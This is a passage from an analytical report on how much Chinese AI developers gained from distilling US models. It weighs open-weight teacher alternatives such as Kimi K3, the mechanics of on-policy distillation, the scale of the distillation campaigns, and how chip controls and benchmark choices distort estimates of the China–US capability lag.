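Open-weight models are the easiest replacement to get. A developer that runs one on its own machines sees all of its output, including the full reasoning trace, and no provider can cut off access. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows free reproduction and broad reuse, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Several stronger models have followed. The table uses scores and licence classes from an Epoch AI edition with data to May 2026, so the scores differ slightly from the September ones used earlier.

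| Teacher | Released | ECI | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | Open weights, unrestricted |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | Open weights, unrestricted |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | Open weights, unrestricted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | Open weights, restricted use |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | Open weights, unrestricted |
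| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Open weights, unrestricted |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 | API only |

A leading Chinese developer could have gained little general ability from using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a teacher. The model scored nine points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, and five points below the open Qwen model that Alibaba had released 11 days before gpt-oss-120b. The uncertainty interval for gpt-oss-120b's score runs from 135.3 to 148.0, so it isn't certain which of the two open models is stronger.

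Licences probably matter less than they seem to. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which Diogenes and Oratis describe in their study notes on the model, *Kimi K3*, as more restrictive than the standard licences on the software released with it. Such a licence would hardly deter a company that was already using Claude through fraudulent accounts.

According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American developer Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently but started its fine-tuning on text generated by Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The venture capital firm points out that the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit the equivalent use. A fully effective restriction would put Moonshot or Alibaba in roughly the same position, without GPT or Claude as a teacher. Kimi was good enough to start Inkling's fine-tuning, but the case doesn't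 show how much better Inkling would have been with Claude as its teacher.

The choice of open teachers improved again in July 2026. The next table shows scores for GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, and Kimi K3, alongside the best US score on each test. All the scores come from Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.2 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
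| CritPt (research-level physics) | 20.9 | 23.4 | 32.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.7 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (hard software engineering) | 67.3 | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 13.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| AutomationBench (automating office tasks) | 12.9 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

On long software projects, a developer that had to learn from GLM-5.2 instead of a US model would have lost a great deal, while one that learned from K3 would apparently have lost nothing. In physics, K3 closed only about a fifth of the gap between GLM-5.2 and US models. These figures somewhat overstate K3's standing against US models, because Moonshot chose which tests to publish and Claude Fable 5 handed over to a fallback model on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks. They still show how quickly the effect of losing a US teacher can change for a particular skill.

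K3 is also affordable as a teacher. Its API returns the reasoning with each answer, and Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), prices output at $15 per million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples, contains about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Buying that many output tokens from K3 would cost about $150,000, plus a smaller charge for the prompts.

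Supply may be a tighter limit than price. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it was short of compute, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Developers can run K3 themselves, but Moonshot recommends using at least 64 linked chips.

### Why an eight-point gap isn't an eight-point loss

The average gap of eight ECI points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, measures how much weaker the replacement teacher is. The student's loss is

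$$\text{loss} = \lambda\,(T_{\text{US}} - T_{\text{open}})$$

where $T_{\text{US}}$ and $T_{\text{open}}$ are the scores of the two teachers and $\lambda$ is the share of the difference between them that is still there in the finished student. If a student always ended up exactly as good as its teacher, $\lambda$ would be 1. In practice a student gets much of its ability from its own pretraining and from reinforcement learning, which don't depend on the teacher in the same way. The table converts the loss into months at the US frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

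| Share that reaches the student ($\lambda$) | Loss in ECI points | Loss in months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The series of Chinese records could reliably detect an increase in the lag of about 2.4 months. A complete and permanent loss of US teachers would cause a larger increase than that only if more than about 35% of the difference reached the student.

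The eight points are also an average over very different developers. The best open-weight teacher in April 2026 was Kimi K2.6. It could replace much of what Claude had offered to developers whose own models were several points weaker than K2.6, but it could not replace Claude for Moonshot, which had built K2.6 and already had its capabilities. Losing US teachers should therefore hurt the leading Chinese developers most, and their models determine the national lag.

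The setback would also be larger if every Chinese developer lost access at once. Some of the replacement open-weight models were probably trained on outputs from Claude or GPT. If Moonshot's next model were weaker without Claude, every developer that trains on Moonshot's outputs would have a weaker teacher in the following round. The formula leaves out this second setback, which would take a year or more to appear.

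### Domestic teachers and on-policy distillation

Developers can also build their own teachers. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3 by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agentic tasks and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled all nine into a single model. The Korean model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines 12 specialists in the same way. Its score on a test of Korean office work rose from 3.4 in the previous generation to 86.8, about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model more than six times as large. The architecture and much else also changed between the two generations, so the gain can't all be attributed to distillation.

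Both developers used on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text that it has written itself. It works as follows:

1. The developer gives the student a prompt, and the student writes an answer.
2. The teacher goes through that answer and, at each token, computes the probability it would have given to every possible next token.
3. The training software compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each point.
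4. It adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer, then starts again with new answers from the improved student.

When there are several teachers, the software picks the one that specialises in the kind of task in the prompt. The usual measure of the difference between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prompt $x$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

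where $y$ is an answer the student has written, $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $p_\theta$ and $q$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence between the two models is 0.31. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the feedback is often only whether the whole answer was right. Ordinary distillation trains the student only on the teacher's outputs, while on-policy distillation also corrects the student where it tends to go wrong.

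Step 2 requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and the US providers' APIs don't supply them. Claude could therefore never have been the teacher in this form of on-policy distillation, and a developer that loses access to Claude can keep using this method as before. An open-weight model can be the teacher, although the method is easier to use when the teacher divides text into the same tokens as the student, as a developer's own models normally do.

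A developer's own best model can't teach a skill it doesn't have. The divergence is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the method pulls the student towards the teacher even where the teacher is wrong. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) says the usual objective encourages imitation "unconditionally". If none of Moonshot's nine teachers can solve a physics problem, distilling them together won't produce a model that can.

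New skills have to come from reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Nathan Lambert thinks a US teacher is most useful for getting those first successes. His post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes a developer entering a field where US models are far ahead, such as the physics in CritPt. The developer could collect a frontier model's answers to some of the problems, train on them first, and then continue with its own methods.

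Without such a teacher, the developer can have its own model try each problem many times and keep the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* recommends this as a fallback and calls it "a bit inefficient in compute". How inefficient depends on the problem. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one correct solution:

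| Who attempts the problem | Chance of success | Attempts per solution | Tokens per solution, at 20,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student, on a fairly easy problem | 20% | 5 | 100,000 |
| The student, on a very hard problem | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 million |
| A US teacher, on the same hard problem | 25% | 4 | 80,000 |

These success rates are invented, but they show why the essay's description fits easy problems better than hard ones. On the hard problem, the developer without a teacher needs 250 times as many tokens, and Chinese developers are short of compute. But the developer doesn't need to collect many solutions this way, because reinforcement learning can take over once the success rate has risen a little. K3 already scores 23.4% on CritPt, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 20.9%, so it can evidently solve some problems in the field that Lambert chose as his example.

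For problems that no available model can solve, a developer could pay people to write solutions. US developers already do this through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which earn billions of dollars by hiring experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. According to Interconnected, a similar Chinese industry is likely to develop if there is demand, because the business has low margins and is easy to enter. If an expert took four hours per problem at $100 an hour, 10,000 solutions would cost $4 million, which a large developer could afford to get started in a new field. A million would cost $400 million, so paying people can't replace using a model to generate general-purpose training data.

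### When the stronger model teaches worse

A better model may not make a better teacher, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Lambert reports that the two leading open projects on reasoning data, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had great difficulty updating their methods to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often a smaller model that nobody had expected. He suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because researchers can modify and experiment with them.

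The reason may be that a student can't learn from answers that are too advanced for it. Suppose a strong model answers a counting question by naming a theorem and giving the result, while a weaker one lists the cases and adds them up. Both answers are right, but a student that can't apply the theorem can learn only from the second. In such cases, $\lambda$ in the formula above is negative, and a developer that loses the stronger teacher is better off.

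Experiments that keep the student fixed also suggest that the choice of teacher matters less than what the teacher's outputs include. In *The Distillation Game*, switching between GPT, Claude and Gemini as the teacher changed Llama-3.2-3B's score on school maths problems by only about three percentage points, far less than leaving out the working did. On the harder MATH set, the choice of teacher changed the score by about four points, which is a meaningful difference when scores ranged from 12% to 16%. All three teachers were American and far better than the student at this kind of maths. Differences between teachers may matter more when the student is nearly as good as they are.

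OpenThoughts and Olmo are also public projects that train fairly small models. A company with a large research team may well have worked out how to learn from Claude even though these projects have not. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese developers probably innovate a lot in distilling leading API models because they have so few chips.

### How much text the campaigns could have supplied

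Lambert estimated that the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He considered a set ten times as large quite reasonable, so these exchanges could have supplied all of it.

The September counts are much higher, but an exchange doesn't always yield a new training example. In agentic coding, each request also sends back the files and messages from earlier ones, which a student needs to learn only once. The amount of useful text is

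$$\text{tokens kept} = N \times \tau \times k$$

where $N$ is the number of exchanges, $\tau$ is the amount of new text from the teacher in each one, and $k$ is the share that the developer uses for training. The next table applies three sets of assumptions to Anthropic's counts for May to July 2026, which were 23 million exchanges for Moonshot and 151 million for Alibaba.

| New tokens per exchange | Share kept | Moonshot, billion tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's set | Alibaba, billion tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
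|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 30% | 35 | 1.7 | 227 | 11 |
| 25,000 | 100% | 575 | 29 | 3,775 | 189 |

The bottom row, 3.8 trillion tokens, is too high to believe, at least for Alibaba. It is about a quarter of the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for that model's entire pretraining set. The top row may be too low, but even 2.3 billion tokens is more than four times the size of Tülu 3, a well-known fine-tuning set from 2024 with about 500 million.

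Under the middle assumptions, blocking 90% of exchanges would have left Alibaba with 23 billion tokens, slightly more than the whole Olmo 3 set. Moonshot would have had 3.5 billion, about a third of the OpenThoughts 3 set, so the block might have affected it. A restriction that reduces traffic without stopping it could therefore have no effect on the heaviest users.

DeepSeek's exchange count has changed the most. In February, Lambert wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. In July, Anthropic counted 12.1 million in 14 days, about 80 times as many. That is too many to dismiss in the same way, although some of them were requests from DeepSeek's own customers that it passed on to Claude.

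These counts show only that the campaigns were large enough to matter. They can't show how much a student gained, because the benefit depends on which prompts the developer chose. Lambert says that finding good prompts, especially ones with a way to check the answer, is now often the hardest part of building a training set.

### Grading answers and writing code

Some of the most valuable uses of a US model may not involve copying its answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, using it as the reward model in reinforcement learning. This is useful for work such as essays or business advice, where software can't check whether an answer is right. The analyst scaling01 counts this as distillation because the stronger model's judgement shapes the weaker one.

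Lambert doubts that grading contributed much. In February he thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude inside a live training run, because its access was spread so widely across different accounts. In his later post he replied to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation was moving into reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert wrote that model graders give messy signals and that Chinese developers couldn't afford to use a model like Fable this way.

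The cost of a grader may not be prohibitive. If a training run produces 10 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each and the grader reads every attempt once, it reads 200 billion input tokens, which would cost $600,000 at K3's list price of $3 per million. A large company could afford even ten times that. Reliability is the more serious problem, because a training run that depends on a grader stalls when the provider bans the company's accounts.

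A Chinese lab can also use its own model in place of a US teacher. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on the model's own grading of its answers against written criteria, along with tasks that software could check. A model that grades itself may miss its own mistakes, so a stronger outside grader should still help, particularly with open-ended work. Moonshot used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge all the models on one of the benchmarks it published for K3. This was for testing rather than training, but it suggests that Moonshot could get a US grader when it wanted one.

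Chinese models have caught up most clearly in helping researchers write code, as Claude reportedly did for Alibaba. According to Moonshot's launch announcement, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation in the last stage of the model's own development. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and faster ones let a developer train more with the same hardware. In Moonshot's test, K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 on this work and much better than Opus 4.8. scaling01 also put it level with Fable 5 on an independent kernel benchmark. Since July 2026, a Chinese developer that loses Claude as a coding assistant has therefore had a good replacement for at least kernel optimisation.

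### Moonshot's account of Kimi K3

Moonshot gives a different explanation for K3's progress. It says that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that it gets more capability out of the same amount of compute. Most of the changes it describes are to the model's design:

- Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 of the 93 layers, keeps a running state of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text then doubles the work in those layers, where standard attention would quadruple it.
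- Attention Residuals let a late layer retrieve what much earlier layers produced, which would otherwise fade on its way through the model.
- For each token, the model uses only 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks, so most of its 2.8 trillion parameters add nothing to the cost of that token.

Outside readers have mostly accepted this explanation. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes the efficiency gains to the new attention, the redesigned connections between layers and the greater sparsity. Moonshot, however, credits the 2.5-fold gain to these changes "together with refined training and data recipes", and any answers from Claude would be part of the data recipes. Moonshot doesn't say how much each part contributed.

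Even if all of it came from architecture, that would not show that K3 owed nothing to distillation. A simple way to see this is to treat a model's effective compute as a product:

$$E = C \times a \times d$$

Here $C$ is the compute that the developer spent, $a$ is the efficiency of the architecture and $d$ is the boost from distillation. Suppose US teachers doubled the effective compute of both K2 and K3. Then $d$ is 2 for both models, so the improvement from K2 to K3 comes entirely from $C$ and $a$, and Moonshot's account is completely true. But without distillation, K3 would have had half the effective compute. Moonshot's account explains why K3 is better than K2, whereas the effect of API restrictions depends on how good K3 would have been without Claude.

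A third account comes from the White House. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model through a covert internal platform to build K3, as Quartz (2026) reported. The dates make a large contribution from Fable unlikely. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Fable 5 was switched off for about half that time. Distilled answers are most useful for supervised fine-tuning, and after that stage Moonshot still had to train nine specialists and combine them. Lambert also concludes that Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3 as a teacher.

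Older Claude models could still have contributed to K3. Anthropic says Moonshot had made 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February, well before K3 came out. So Kratsios may be wrong about Fable but right that Moonshot distilled US models on a large scale.

### Most of the catch-up, or very little

The US government makes the strongest claims for distillation, and the official who spoke to Reuters said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. The Straits Times reported that the two people who disputed this called distillation only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena leaderboards, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

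Neither side has published an estimate of the gain from distillation, and both have a stake in the question. Washington is considering sanctions over distillation. Zyphra, whose essay argues that the effect of distillation has been oversold, acknowledges in it that it distils from other models too. Lambert builds open models and relies heavily on generated data.

Lambert agrees with the essay's main argument for a small effect, which is that reinforcement learning brings the large improvements. At that stage a student model learns from its own attempts, which another model can't supply, and generating them takes most of the compute. As developers spend more on that stage, the starting data should account for a smaller share of the final result. The essay adds that each developer has to solve the hard problems at this stage for itself, such as building varied tasks that a model can't cheat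 on.

This is persuasive about where the improvement happens, but it doesn't settle what would be lost without a US teacher. If reinforcement learning in a new field can't start without a few thousand answers from Claude, those answers matter far more than their share of the training suggests. The loss is small because something else can usually do the same job. The essay cites a recent Microsoft model that reportedly learned to reason without traces from other models, though it says some probably got into the training data from the internet.

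How much a US teacher contributes depends on whether a comparable open model is available. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers had no such model to learn from until R1 came out four months later. By August 2026, a developer could buy K3's full reasoning and use it for most of what it would have wanted from Claude. Interconnected expects a complete cut-off to be a "temporary setback" for developers that rely on distillation.

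For a leading developer today, a $\lambda$ between 10% and 25% seems more plausible than one above 50%. In that lower range, losing US teachers altogether would set the developer back by roughly three weeks to two months. The range is a judgement based on the later stages of training not needing a US teacher, the mixed record of stronger teachers, and small-model experiments in which distillation added several points for some students and almost nothing for others. The US official's view would require a much higher $\lambda$. That view might be right for a skill like research physics, where the open teachers are still far behind, but K3's results make it hard to defend for coding.

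## Separating API restrictions from other causes

Chip controls, the pace of US progress, unreleased US models and changes to the benchmarks affected the measured lag between 2024 and 2026. Some of these make the API restrictions look more damaging to Chinese developers than they were, and others hide damage. Comparing Chinese developers with other companies trying to catch up removes part of the distortion. On the ECI, Chinese models did not lose ground to Mistral, xAI or Meta after the 2025 restrictions, but those companies differ so much from Chinese developers that the comparison can't rule out an effect.

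| Other cause | Effect on the apparent harm from API restrictions | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Overstates it | Compare skills or developers with the same supply of chips |
| More smuggled or rented chips | Understates it | The same |
| Faster US progress | Overstates it | Check whether Chinese scores themselves slowed down |
| US companies holding models back for longer | Understates it | Repeat the calculation with dates of internal use |
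| Revisions to an index | Could go either way | Take all scores from one edition |
| Distillation raising test scores more than ability | Overstates the loss of ability | Use private tests |

### Chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Those controls predate every API rule, so only later changes to them can distort a before-and-after comparison. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them twice shortly before OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025. On 2 December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The following month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out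 new checks for the factories that make and package chips for other companies.

A third rule from that winter, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system. It should not count as a change in chip supply, because the government never enforced it.

The most recent rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several linked sites.

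Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so their deadline is 17 February 2027. The rule therefore can't explain why Chinese models fell further behind in late 2025, but it will distort any comparison that includes models from 2027.

An estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives a sense of how much chips matter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports IFP's finding that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the US a lead of about 13 months. If the lead grows by the same amount each time the compute ratio $R$ doubles, then

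$$\text{lead in months} = 13 \times \frac{\log_2 R}{\log_2 16} = 3.25 \log_2 R$$

Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP also expects remote access to make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Losing all of that remote access would raise $R$ from 16 to about 21 and lengthen the lag by about 1.3 months. Halving Chinese compute would lengthen the lag by 3.25 months. A change in chip supply could therefore easily affect the lag as much as an API rule does.

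IFP also estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. In the formula above, that equals two doublings of compute, or four times as much, which fits Epoch AI's guess of several times but not ten. The 6.5 months is much more than the three weeks to two months suggested earlier as the added lag from losing US teachers, but the two estimates measure different things. IFP's covers everything that Chinese developers gain from distillation, whereas a developer that loses access to Claude can still distill Kimi K3. IFP also based its figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1, and those results may not carry over to a developer close to the frontier.

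Chinese developers may have had better chips in 2026 than US export rules allow. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US companies can't legally export to China. If he is right, those chips may have helped shorten the lag by July 2026 and partly hidden any delay caused by the API restrictions. The ideal correction would be to estimate the compute behind each model and adjust its lag with the formula, but developers rarely publish enough information to do this.

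*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists several ways besides chips that Chinese developers benefit from the United States: espionage, returning researchers, training environments bought from US suppliers, and help from US models with development work. API restrictions can reduce that help, along with distillation, but they don't affect the rest. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can buy training environments far more cheaply a few months after the leaders do. If those prices fell further, the lag could shrink even though the API restrictions were working.

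### A faster US frontier

The US frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with only 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Suppose US and Chinese models both improve by 6 points a year and are seven months apart, which is a gap of 3.5 points. If US models speed up to 14 points a year and Chinese models do the same seven months later, the gap grows to more than 8 points, but the lag is still seven months. An analyst who looked only at scores would think that Chinese developers had fallen further behind.

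Measuring in months avoids that mistake but leaves a less obvious one. If only US models speed up, the backward-looking lag stays at seven months for the next seven months, because Chinese models are still reaching scores that US models passed at the old pace. The lag then grows by more than half a month every month. This delay would look just like the one expected between an API rule and its effect on finished models.

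For late 2025, a faster US frontier can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese record scores themselves had nearly stopped rising.

The uneven timing of US releases also distorts the lag. OpenAI released o3 about five weeks before the trend line through the leading US models reached o3's score, so Chinese models that scored just below o3 look further behind than they would if US progress had been steady. The table compares the average release-day lag of Chinese records, interpolated between US models as before, with the lag behind Epoch AI's trend line.

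| Chinese records released | Number | Lag behind US models | Lag behind the US trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2025 | 3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| September–December 2025 | 3 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| January–April 2026 | 4 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| May–July 2026 | 2 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

This correction makes it slightly more plausible that Anthropic's ownership ban lengthened the lag. The lag behind individual US models fell by about a month from March 2026, when the ban could first have affected finished models. Measured against the trend, the lag hardly changed, at 6.8 months for the three records from November to January and 7.0 for the five from March onwards. Even with the correction, most of the growth in the lag happened before March.

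### Models that US companies held back

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), employees could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. scaling01 dated the model to April, partly because the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described.

The choice of date for Mythos Preview makes almost no difference to K3's backward-looking lag. K3 scored 157.3, well below the 161 estimated for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview counts from February, it replaces GPT-5.4 Pro as the first US model above K3, and the lag changes from 4.4–5.3 months to 4.7–5.3 months.

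The choice of date matters more for a stronger Chinese model. A hypothetical model released on 1 December 2026 with a score of 160 would be 7.3 to 8.9 months behind the frontier based on public releases, or 9.2 to 9.8 months behind if Mythos Preview is dated to its internal use. scaling01's projection of the forward-looking lag for Mythos Preview also rises, from 11 months to more than 12, if the count starts when Anthropic's employees got access.

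ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the US lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. If that adjustment were constant, it would not affect a before-and-after comparison. But if US companies held models back for one month in 2024 and three in 2026, the public figures would understate the lag's growth by two months. Correcting for this requires knowing when developers in both countries first had each model internally, and they seldom publish those dates.

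Withholding a model from release also prevents others from distilling it. This may therefore slow Chinese developers down, as well as making their lag look shorter than it is. Neither effect is caused by restrictions on API access.

### Revised indexes and flattering scores

In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so an analyst can't subtract an older gap from those 18 points and attribute the difference to API restrictions. The analyst can correct for the new tests by scoring the same models on both versions of the index. If the old version puts the models four months apart and the new one five and a half, the new tests account for one and a half months of any increase in the lag between the two versions.

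Epoch AI also revises ECI scores, so an analyst who takes all the scores from one edition should still check whether the result holds in earlier editions.

Other measures showed the gap narrowing in 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. A percentage gap can shrink simply because both countries' models are nearing the maximum score on a test, so these figures would be weak evidence that API restrictions had failed even if they came from a single consistent index.

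Distillation can also raise a model's test scores more than its general ability. Suppose learning from Claude adds three ECI points to a Chinese model's score but only two points' worth of general ability. Losing access to Claude would then lengthen the measured lag by 2.6 months but the lag in general ability by only 1.7 months. Private tests such as CAISI's PortBench reduce this problem.

Developers can also make their models look better by choosing which results to publish. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and that none tested long documents, cybersecurity or serious mathematics.

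### Comparing Chinese developers with other followers

A difference-in-differences estimate compares how much two groups changed. Here, it takes the change in the Chinese lag and subtracts the change in the lag of a company that the restrictions did not target:

$$\text{effect} = (L^{\text{China}}_{\text{after}} - L^{\text{China}}_{\text{before}}) - (L^{\text{other}}_{\text{after}} - L^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}})$$

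Faster US progress makes every follower look further behind, so the subtraction should remove much of that effect. It also removes the effect of any index revision that shifts both groups equally. It does not remove the effect of chip controls, because they apply to China but not to the other companies.

Mistral, a French developer, is a natural comparison because it kept lawful access to US models. xAI and Meta also kept access, and neither has led the ECI, so they are comparisons too. The next table uses each company's best models from spring or summer 2025 and from 2026, as listed in Epoch AI's September edition, and pairs each with the Chinese record closest in date. The "before" models came out too early for the 2025 access rules to have had much effect, and the "after" models came out more than six months after Anthropic's ownership ban. Lags are in months, interpolated between US models,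 and the effects are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Company | Models | Lag | Chinese models | Lag | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Medium 3, Medium 3.5 | 8.3 → 16.4 | R1-0528, Kimi K2.6 | 5.7 → 6.1 | −7.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4.6 | 2.8 → 6.3 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Kimi K3 | 3.8 → 4.9 | −2.4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.3 → 7.6 | R1-0528, Kimi K3 | 5.7 → 4.9 | −0.2 |

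All three numbers are negative, which means that in each comparison Chinese models gained ground relative to the other company. Taken literally, the Mistral row would mean that the restrictions put Chinese developers almost eight months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, which is absurd. Mistral fell behind for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. Even at the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Medium 3.5, Mistral's lag would have grown by more than four months, so noise in that score doesn't fully explain the result.

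The estimate assumes that the Chinese lag and Mistral's would have changed by the same amount without the restrictions. Before the 2025 rules, however, they moved in opposite directions. Mistral's lag grew from 3.6 months in July 2024, when it released Large 2, to 8.3 months in May 2025, while the Chinese lag fell from at least 15 months to 5.7 over roughly the same period. There is therefore no reason to expect that they would have moved together afterwards if the restrictions had not been introduced. xAI and Meta are flawed comparisons for other reasons. Unlike Chinese developers, both can buy all the Nvidia chips they can pay for, and Meta's result also reflects its move from Llama to a new family of models.

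The comparison also assumes that the restrictions did not affect the other companies. That is roughly true of Anthropic's ownership ban but not of the limits on reasoning traces, since Mistral gets the same summaries from Claude as everyone else. Mistral therefore can't serve as a comparison for those limits, because if hiding the traces slowed all followers equally, the estimate would be zero however large the harm.

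US providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so even with lawful access, these companies can't lawfully train such models on US outputs. Sequoia Capital calls a lawful way for Western developers to do this the "missing direct route". If Mistral obeys the terms, it had no data distilled from US models to lose in 2025. The estimate then tests whether Chinese developers lost an advantage that Mistral never had. That is still useful to know, but it doesn't show how far a developer would have got with unrestricted access to Claude.

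Mistral's Large 4 preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, while the leading Chinese open-weight models scored 44 to 46. Mistral was well behind, but one score per company isn't enough to tell whether the gap had grown since the restrictions began.

The xAI and Meta rows make a large effect from the restrictions harder to believe. If the restrictions added three months to the Chinese lag, then without them Chinese developers would have gained about three months on Meta and more than five on xAI in a little over a year, despite having far fewer chips. That isn't impossible, but supporters of a large effect would need to explain the source of the extra progress.

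### Comparing skills

Comparing different skills within the same developer's models better separates the effects of API restrictions from those of chip shortages. A shortage of compute should affect most skills, while losing access to a teacher model should do the most harm to the skills the developer was distilling from it. In Interconnects, Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" and expects the biggest boosts where a developer has no complete training process of its own.

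Agentic coding is the skill most likely to depend on a US teacher model. ChinaTalk considers it the field where Chinese developers have borrowed most, and notes that it was the focus of MiniMax's campaign, the largest that Anthropic disclosed in February. If the access rules had worked by July 2026, Chinese models should have fallen further behind in coding than in mathematics. But K3 roughly matched US models in coding and trailed them by more than seven months on FrontierMath.

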